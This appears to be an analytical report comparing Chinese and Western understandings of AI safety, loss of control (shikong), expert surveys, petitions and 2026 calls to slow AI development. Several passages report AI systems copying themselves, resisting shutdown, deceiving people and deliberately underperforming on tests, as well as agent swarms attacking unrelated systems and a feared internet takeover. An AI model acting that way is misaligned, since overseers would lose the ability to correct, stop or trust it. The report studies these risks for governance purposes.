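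The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which engineers distinguish in English. Zhao Xingyu's *Not All anquan Is the Same* (2026) gives a rough rule that safety means a system doesn't harm its surroundings, and security means threats in the surroundings don't harm the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a bend has a safety problem. If a criminal breaks into its software, it has a security problem, which may well cause an accident too.

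The Chinese word *anquan* usually covers both safety and security, so "AI safety" and "AI security" are both *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全). In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and crime. Translated with *anquan*, the old and new names would be the same in Chinese.

Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, thinks Chinese researchers understand the difference between safety and security, but they have to explain it each time, and it tends to disappear from forms and checklists. Suppose a carmaker claims to have dealt with every hazard it identified, but an attacker could install a fake software update that changes what the car detects. If the paperwork uses *anquan* for everything, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is long enough and never ask for evidence about attackers. Zhao wants to keep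 *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word for guarding people and property, for security.

*Anquan* also has a political meaning. Decoding China's *Security* explains that the official idea of "comprehensive national security" covers politics, the economy and culture, and is mainly meant to protect the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese experts sometimes combine this meaning with the others. In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guide to nearly thirty risks. In commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Most Western safety researchers would readily support the aim of protecting humanity's survival, but they might ask what "social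 stability" includes.

Official translators have to choose an English word each time. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in Chinese and English.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障 | How to guarantee *anquan* | "How to ensure security" |
| 确保安全可控 | Ensure *anquan* and controllability | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" |
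| 发展和安全并重 | Give equal weight to development and *anquan* | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | *Anquan*, reliable, controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
| 防范失控 | Guard against *shikong* | "forestall loss of control" |

The third phrase changes the most in translation. In Chinese, Xi balances safety against development, but the English sounds like a promise to put a lot of weight on safety. The first phrase could mean either "safety" or "security". In the newsletter Sinocism's unofficial translation of *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Xi (2026) asks about "safety".

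This ambiguity matters less for the many demands in the scientists' statements that name a specific behaviour. "An AI system copying itself without permission" means the same thing in either language. The ambiguity is a bigger problem where the signatories used "safety" as a category. The Oxford statement, for example, demands that a third of research budgets go to safety. A company that read this as *anquan* could count its defences against hackers and its filters for illegal content, and might reach a third without doing any research on keeping AI under control.

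### What counts as losing control

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military law scholar Li Qiang writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. Li proposes defining an AI system as out of control if it fails to work towards the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

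The "or" makes this definition very broad, because the first half would include an ordinary malfunction that somebody could quickly fix. Li also quotes a passage of Framework 2.0 that applies *shikong* to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that extremists might get this knowledge from an AI system. Western researchers would call that misuse. The Singapore contributors used a narrower definition, in which people gradually hand over control or AI systems actively undermine it. The table applies both usages to four invented cases.

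| Case | *Shikong*, in Li's paper | Loss of control, in the Singapore agendas |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot keeps fetching the wrong goods but stops on command | Yes | No |
| A terrorist gets weapons instructions from a chatbot | Yes, in the sense quoted from Framework 2.0 | No, this is misuse |
| Officials gradually stop checking an AI system's decisions | Probably, since nobody effectively supervises it | Possibly, as a gradual handover |
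| An AI agent copies itself and resists shutdown | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese usage therefore covers what worries Western researchers, along with other things. Framework 2.0 is, if anything, more dramatic than most Western texts. It doesn't rule out sudden leaps in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

A demand or promise to prevent *shikong* in the broad sense also covers runaway AI. But someone who warns that *shikong* is a serious risk may be thinking mostly of faulty robots and terrorists, and may consider runaway AI a fantasy. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by describing the event, as the Oxford signatories did when they warned of systems escaping human control.

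Control also comes in degrees. Li suggests applying to AI, by analogy, two standards that international law uses to decide when a state controls other people's actions. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. A company that sets an AI agent's goals and then lets it work alone for a week arguably has overall control of it but not effective control of each step. A rule requiring "human control" would permit that agent under the looser standard and forbid it under the stricter one.

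### What Xi may have meant by human control

In the same speech, Xi said that AI should always be under human control. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, includes two attempts to interpret this remark. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) has been in Chinese AI policy for years, and she lists several other possible meanings, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

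She isn't sure that China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" hints that they might be. The Chinese word for "inherent", *neisheng* (内生), literally means arising from within, so he could have been thinking of flaws in the models themselves.

Arcesati also points to an essay that the party's main theory journal published just before the speech. This is probably *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a tool of humans"), published under the pen name Wen Ping (2026). Wen worries that people will stop judging for themselves and submit to whatever an algorithm recommends. Wen also worries that work might shrink to labelling data, and that systems the public can't understand or question might decide who gets information, resources and opportunities. Wen proposes laws, ethics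 reviews, corporate accountability and better public education about AI, but doesn't mention systems that deceive their designers or resist shutdown.

If Xi meant what Wen meant, an American who took "loss of control" to mean a runaway system would have misunderstood him. But the two worries overlap somewhat, because the Singapore definition includes people gradually handing over control, and Wen describes an early stage of something like that. The remedies differ more, since teaching the public about algorithms won't stop an AI agent from copying itself.

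Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Xi gave safety a prominent place this time and called for early warning systems, whereas leaders had previously mentioned it near the end of their remarks or only out of duty. Her explanation is that safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but a country near the frontier has to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

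Xi has not signed any of the scientists' statements, so his usage doesn't show what the Chinese signatories meant. His usage still matters because his government may one day adopt their words. In the paragraph where he called for human control, he also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, presumably a complaint about American chip controls. If officials interpret a scientific statement on AI *anquan* in light of that paragraph, they could take it as support for lifting the controls.

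### Talks at cross purposes

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The participants soon found that they could not understand each other precisely because they lacked shared definitions (Brookings, 2025). By February 2023, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two sides had jointly interpreted 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. In Munich two years later, the two teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risks and both defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

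Brookings' *Glossary of Artificial Intelligence Terms* explains that the teams built parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that each could see what the other meant. News reports nevertheless describe the result as a shared glossary. Parallel glossaries are more honest than a single list of compromise definitions would have been. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the exercise was about "understanding why we define things differently".

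The newsletter Geopolitechs has published two first-hand accounts by a former international lawyer who took part in several unofficial exchanges. The first followed the only official US-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. In it, the lawyer described American experts asking whether China took "existential risks" seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and American export controls. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation because its companies had to watermark content, use lawful training data and pass safety evaluations.

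The account also defines existential risks as the use of AI to control or make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many Western researchers would rank a system that escapes human control first among existential risks. So a Chinese expert who said they took existential risks seriously might have been thinking of weapons rather than loss of control.

Two years later the differences were still obvious. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Chinese policymakers and industry people still focused on chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright, while the Americans talked about deception, catastrophe and agents getting out of control. Some of the Americans suggested that both countries build a hard-coded kill switch into frontier systems.

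These accounts are valuable, but they are weaker evidence of ambiguity than they seem. A Chinese official who responds to a question about AI safety by complaining about chips may understand the question but prefer to discuss something else. People can also agree on a definition but disagree about which problems matter most. The writer was also describing policymakers and company staff, whose priorities may be very different from those of Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi.

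In *Ahead of Beijing*, the Americans Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe six days in Shanghai and Beijing, where they argued that loss of control threatens both countries. They came home more hopeful in April 2026, concluding that there is a basis for structured dialogue. But they went to make "the American case", and they describe their own arguments in detail and their hosts' replies hardly at all. Their trip shows, encouragingly, that Chinese institutions will listen to arguments about loss of control, but not that the hosts agreed with them about what it is.

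### Comparisons of public documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones to measure how much they overlap. The documents include laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers collected them in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations, so joint statements couldn't inflate the agreement they found.

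The researchers read each text line by line and tagged passages with the risks and governance approaches they mentioned, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. This gave them 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. For each topic, two researchers separately judged how far the countries agreed, then discussed their differences until they settled on a grade. Agreement was "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding in both countries, "moderate" if there was some overlap but also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphasis.

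| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of interpretability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing and registration, watermarking, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on data and computing power, liability, pilots and testbeds |

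This table could support the sceptical view. All four topics with strong overlap nearly fail the opposite test, since nobody campaigns for unreliable AI or against consulting stakeholders. Agreement tends to be weaker on more contested topics.

Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to find promising subjects for dialogue, so they discuss only the strong and moderate topics. They list the six weak ones without explanation, although these would be the most interesting for a test of ambiguity. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. None of this makes the findings wrong, but they should be read as the results of a search for common ground.

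A single grade can also cover different levels of overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" is graded moderate, but Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and little Chinese recognition of AI persuasion as a danger. They found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, which American documents discussed far more.

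Chinese and American documents both call for tests before and after release, but the tests were for different things. The Chinese think tank CAICT put hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than the internet alone does. A model that recites textbook chemistry could fail the first kind of test and pass the second. Siddiqui and colleagues thought the two approaches were converging, and CAICT later renamed the category "bottom lines" or "red lines".

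"Registration" has a similar problem. The reporting rule in Biden's order depended on computing power, whereas companies in China have to file algorithms that could mobilise the public or shape its opinion. A small model with a huge audience might have to be filed in China but fall outside the American rule, while the reverse could be true of a powerful model that never leaves the laboratory.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) covers only extreme risks. Wasil and Durgin searched for public statements in Chinese with terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", favouring those by officials and by scholars who advise them, and used a similar procedure for the United States. They didn't intend the collection to be systematic or try to describe the debate about how likely the risks are.

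Wasil and Durgin found people in both China and the United States who worry about intelligence explosions and about AI that escapes human control. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University described AI that harms people to defend its own "right to survive". American senators heard similar warnings from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bengio. But Wasil and Durgin attribute the Chinese fear of existential risk to "some influential minority" of scholars.

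The clearest difference was political censorship. A Chinese standard for generative AI lists content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main risks, and requires companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. It also calls for caution with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The standard treats both concerns as part of *anquan*.

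Studies like these can establish what people and institutions say in public, but not what those people believe or how much weight an official document carries when a minister has to choose between safety and growth. Counting passages doesn't help much either, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive-branch documents, and Donald Trump has since revoked the most important of these, Biden's order. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the new administration avoids the word "safety".

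Selection is a more serious weakness of the second study. If only one expert in fifty feared runaway AI, a search for experts with that fear would still find plenty to quote in two countries of this size. The people quoted in the study also include Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, who have all signed IDAIS statements, so their quotations can't independently confirm that those statements reflect wider opinion.

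The comparisons cover only one of the three questions that critics say the joint documents avoid. That question is evaluations, on which the first study found agreement in principle but differences in content. Neither study compares estimates of how likely loss of control is. Wasil and Durgin quote an American congressman who said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance deserves attention, but he was arguing for caution, not giving an estimate. Neither study compares opinions on a pause. The nearest category is controls on data and computing power, where the overlap was weak and unexplained.

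### Real overlap or borrowed vocabulary

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites this as an example of a belief to treat with caution. Its example of "imagined convergence" is a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies published in Chinese and English in December 2024.

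Chinese institutions use Western vocabulary about AI risk with domestic audiences too, which suggests they did not borrow it merely to please foreigners. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that Framework 2.0 is addressed mostly to Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Its drafters also propose measures, such as circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, that make sense only if they have runaway systems in mind.

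But Sheehan and Singer also note that China's binding AI rules have so far been driven by control of politically sensitive content, and they don't expect that to change. They say one of the party's fears is that AI will escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A party that wants to stay in power has its own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls. This fits Sunstein's idea that people can agree on a result for different reasons, and such agreement could still support a ban on self-copying systems.

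The different reasons would matter when a measure serves only one of the aims. For example, filters for political content protect the party but do nothing about deceptive models. Outside inspection of a model's code might reveal deception, but Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts suspect joint evaluations could be used for spying.

The evidence therefore supports real overlap on specific dangers, although loss of control received much less emphasis in China than in the United States, at least until 2024. It also suggests that broad words such as "safety", "controllable" and "evaluation" mean different things in China and the West. The IDAIS red lines mostly concern specific dangers. A promise by both governments to "evaluate frontier models before release" would depend on one of the broad words, and each government could keep it by running tests that the other considered irrelevant.

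## What individual scientists say about loss of control and a pause

Scientists answering an anonymous survey don't have to agree on wording with anyone, so their answers can help explain why the joint documents contain no odds of losing control of AI and no position on a general pause. If Chinese and Western researchers gave clearly different answers, disagreement between the two blocs would be a likely reason for these gaps. If researchers within each bloc are already divided, drafters from a single bloc would have had the same trouble agreeing.

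### Surveys of experts

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked about 20,000 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Fewer than 3,000 replied, and half of those said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they took the doomers' view of AI for granted. If many others refused for the same reason, the results overstate how worried the field is.

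In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each profession's average rating for five of the statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
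|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
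| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The first and third percentages add up to 120%. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, which shows that the 77% who agreed with the first statement committed themselves to little. That statement is about as easy to accept as a heading in the Singapore agendas.

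The widest gap in the table is between safety researchers and everyone else, although only about ten safety researchers took part and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Field also asked when people should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible. This was the closest the survey came to asking about a pause. Safety researchers mostly chose "Eventually, but not soon", but Field found little consensus within or between professions.

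If ten of these respondents were picked at random, the chance that none of them would think the risks overstated is 0.57^10, or about 0.4%. If those ten had to write a joint statement by consensus, they would almost certainly have to leave out the size of the risk, whatever their nationalities. This calculation applies better to the broad Singapore groups than to the self-selected ones at IDAIS.

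Field published no results by country, and NeurIPS authors include many Chinese researchers, so the sample isn't purely Western. But the highest and lowest estimates that Field cites both come from scientists who have spent years at American universities. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Those two estimates are about as far apart as any Chinese and Western estimates could be.

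Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to study what divides such people. They extracted the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The other guests also disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, but the International AI Safety Report traces the dispute to similar questions. This pattern of disagreement might also explain why joint texts are more definite about experiments on existing models than about the odds of a future disaster.

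### How weak the Chinese data are

The best survey from China is old, and only some of its respondents were researchers. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid replies collected between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Anyone could answer, and Zeng and Sun spread the link through WeChat, China's main messaging app. About 29% of the respondents, or roughly 300 people, worked in AI. Zeng Yi, who co-wrote the paper, has also signed IDAIS statements, so some of the people he reached may have shared his concerns.

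One question was "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?" Strong AI meant AI that equals or surpasses people at everything. Overall, 68% answered yes, and people outside AI were somewhat more likely to do so than people in the field. Among respondents who held honours from Chinese scientific bodies, a group of only about sixty, 72% said yes.

Yet 77% of all respondents thought that people should develop strong AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% considered it an existential risk and still thought people should develop it. They may have thought the risk was small, or that the benefits were enormous. Zeng and Sun report no estimates of the size of the risk, and nothing about a pause.

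Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities for *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* Eighty percent agreed that AI will do more good than harm. The students also ranked AI last among possible threats to humanity's existence, according to the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, although 85% wanted the government to regulate it.

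The 2021 survey doesn't reliably show that Chinese experts are more worried than Western ones, and the student survey doesn't reliably show that young Chinese people are hardly worried, because the answers depend on the type of question. Anyone who can imagine a disaster can answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, whereas a ranking requires people to compare AI with nuclear war. No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers in China and the West for the odds of losing control in the same words and then compared the answers. The surveys therefore show that the joint statements could omit odds even if Chinese and Western scientists' views didn't differ, but they can't rule out a difference.

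### What Chinese scientists say in their own words

Public speeches and interviews are less anonymous, but they at least come from the right people. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three prominent scientists whom Western journalists seldom quote and whose views differ noticeably.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. By mid-2025 he was arguing that it was better to speed up defences than to slow AI down. He compared AI to a spear and said that if it is too sharp, people should build stronger shields rather than blunt it. He gave no sign of regretting his signature and claimed that the letter had delayed GPT-5. Logogram considers that claim implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

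Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capabilities should improve at the same rate. Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind, and Zhou says it has. But he uses the idea mainly to argue for more safety research, and his laboratory does a good deal of it.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, has said that people will lose control of machines that become more intelligent than they are. In 2022 he also said that "we have already lost control" of machines that were still rudimentary. He was using the phrase in the broad Chinese sense of *shikong*, to mean that neural networks are hard to steer, not that they had escaped. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him some reason to stress the danger.

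Logogram warns that Chinese scientists rarely contradict party policy in public, though they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership hasn't settled. Most of these remarks were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not trying to impress foreigners.

The Chinese regulars at IDAIS are blunter. In 2023 Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that the risk of AI causing human extinction "will be present" in the short and long term, and in 2025 Andrew Yao said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Both quotations are in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, picked them to show that China might cooperate, so they are not necessarily typical.

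But even these two gave no probabilities in the remarks that MIRI quotes, although nobody from the other bloc was editing them. Scientists may dislike putting numbers on something so uncertain, and to that extent negotiation doesn't explain why the joint texts lack probabilities.

### Signatures on sharper texts

A person can only sign a finished petition as written or decline, so a signature on a demanding one is evidence of the signer's views. Four petitions are relevant, and the table includes only the Chinese names that the sources confirm.

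| Petition | What it asks for | Chinese signatories include | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to developing models beyond GPT-4 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi | What happens after six months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | The odds and every remedy |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Red lines from governments by the end of 2026 | Zeng Yi | Exactly where the lines run |
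| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Who enforces the ban and who judges the conditions |

The second petition, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is the least demanding, as its signatories show. Zhang and Zeng signed it, but so did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who were racing to build advanced AI and had no intention of stopping. People who wanted to ban advanced AI could sign it too.

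The pause letter divided Western experts much more. Bengio and Russell signed it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying the models of 2023 for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. So a Chinese scientist who declined to sign would have been doing the same as many Western experts, and the American objection had nothing to do with China.

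*Global Call for AI Red Lines* sets a deadline, which most IDAIS demands lack, and warns that people may soon struggle to keep "meaningful human control" over AI. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that some of its supporters were working or had worked for Baidu, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind. This is a wider range of employers than in the first four IDAIS lists, but former staff are freer to speak than current ones, so their support is little evidence of the companies' views.

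Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the strongest of the four, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. Bengio and Russell also signed, so all four founders of IDAIS have asked for a ban that no IDAIS statement contains. The London text's lack of a ban six months later therefore can't be explained by the Chinese founders refusing to sign one. A better explanation is the meeting's narrow subject or an objection from another participant.

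Both of the ban's conditions are vague in the strict sense. "Broad" consensus might mean agreement among 60% of scientists or 95%, and the statement doesn't define who counts as a scientist. The required public support could mean support from Americans, from Chinese people or from people worldwide.

But vagueness affects a ban like this differently from the IDAIS demands. A developer can claim to be below a safety threshold that has no number and carry on. If the condition for lifting a ban has no number, the ban stays in place as long as there is serious dispute about whether the world has met it. The signatories can therefore agree that nothing satisfies them yet without agreeing on what would. Field's figures suggest that the first condition is indeed unmet, since only 35% of the experts thought that people can always turn AI off. Zeng Yi made a similar point in a discussion with Senator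 Bernie Sanders in April 2026, saying that nobody has "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough".

The statement easily passes the opposite test, because several leading companies are openly trying to build what it would forbid. It does badly on the five-part test, since it doesn't specify who would impose the ban or what the penalty for breaking it would be. Signing it also commits a person to less than it seems to. The organisers describe superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and someone who thinks that is fifty years away could sign without wanting any current project to stop.

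### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By 4 August, more than 1,300 people had signed it, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

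The request is milder than the headlines about it. A researcher can want a way to slow AI development while thinking that a slowdown will probably never be necessary. OpenAI helped to shape the wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also acknowledged that no company is in a position to slow down alone, which is why they turned to the government.

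The petition comes from only one bloc. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists only American and British employers, and an engineer at Alibaba would have had little reason to petition Washington. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter were therefore unwilling to be named in support of a mild request that their own chief executives supported. This suggests that Western employees are cautious in public too, which matters to readers who discount Chinese scientists' public statements because of political pressure.

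Amodei went further on 12 September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models so that safety work can catch up. He doesn't want to halt training, but a deliberate slowdown until some condition is met is still a pause in the broad sense. He had changed his mind since 2023 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a more definite forecast about AI acting on its own than anything in the IDAIS statements, though he too gives no probability.

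His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. He says the steps need not come strictly in order.

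Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said there can't be a moratorium without losing the lead to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). President Trump called fears of extinction a "hoax" in the same week. The disagreement over a pause is therefore at least as clear within the United States as it is between the United States and China.

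### How people in China reacted

Chinese reactions to Amodei's plan are poor evidence of Chinese opinion about slowing down, because he tied the plan to measures for holding China back. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wrote that such measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. But he acknowledged that worldwide pacing "will require cooperation with China".

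A Chinese scientist could fear loss of control and still reject this plan. Suppose she puts the chance of losing control at 20% and thinks the plan would reduce it to 15%. If she would rather accept the extra five percentage points of risk than a lasting American lead, she should reject it. An American who put the risk at 1% might support the plan because he likes the export controls. Their answers would therefore be almost useless as evidence of how worried each of them is.

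The Chinese government didn't reply to the safety argument directly. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador who no longer speaks for the government, took a softer tone at a security conference in Beijing. He said that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because there was a growing need for cooperation.

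In the same month, TC260, the main Chinese standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published the third edition of its safety framework. As MIRI quotes it, the framework warns that AI has shown a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", and that its speed and direction may exceed human control. It also covers reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests. Amodei had given much the same reasons for slowing down. The framework is stronger evidence that officials are concerned than the ministry's reply is that they are indifferent, because the ministry was answering an American who had just proposed to widen his country's lead.

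The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Su was talking about the remedy and Wagner about the danger, so both could easily be right.

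The academics who commented in the state press mostly questioned Amodei's motives. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reprinted from the Global Times, quotes three people. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, called the proposals "groundless" and "hostile". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that companies gain from making AI look more dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure and investors value them more highly.

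None of them denied that AI could escape control. Liu said that people should take long-term risks seriously, and in April 2025 Xiao had written in favour of cooperation between China and the United States on AI's "existential risks". Suspicion of Amodei's motives wasn't limited to China. The same article quotes an American investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

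The Global Times chose its commentators and is unlikely to have printed one who supported the plan. None of the three is known to have signed the petitions. Yao's and Zhang Ya-Qin's views would be the most interesting, since they had already signed a call for a ban that applies to every country equally. The coverage doesn't report their opinion of Amodei's version, so we don't know whether they support it.

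Chinese AI companies appear to have said nothing official. The closest thing to a company view is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, partly translated in Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu specialises in writing the low-level code that makes models run fast, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. He strongly distrusts Anthropic and thinks everyone should have cheap access to the best models, which is why he works on open ones. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it, and several Chinese news outlets published sympathetic articles.

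Liu was mourning his craft and worrying about who will own AI, not warning that it might escape. But he also wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would develop anyway and end his career in the same way, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". "Pacing the Frontier" gave its signatories' own government much the same reason for why they needed its help.

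## What joint statements have led to: official talks and testing rules

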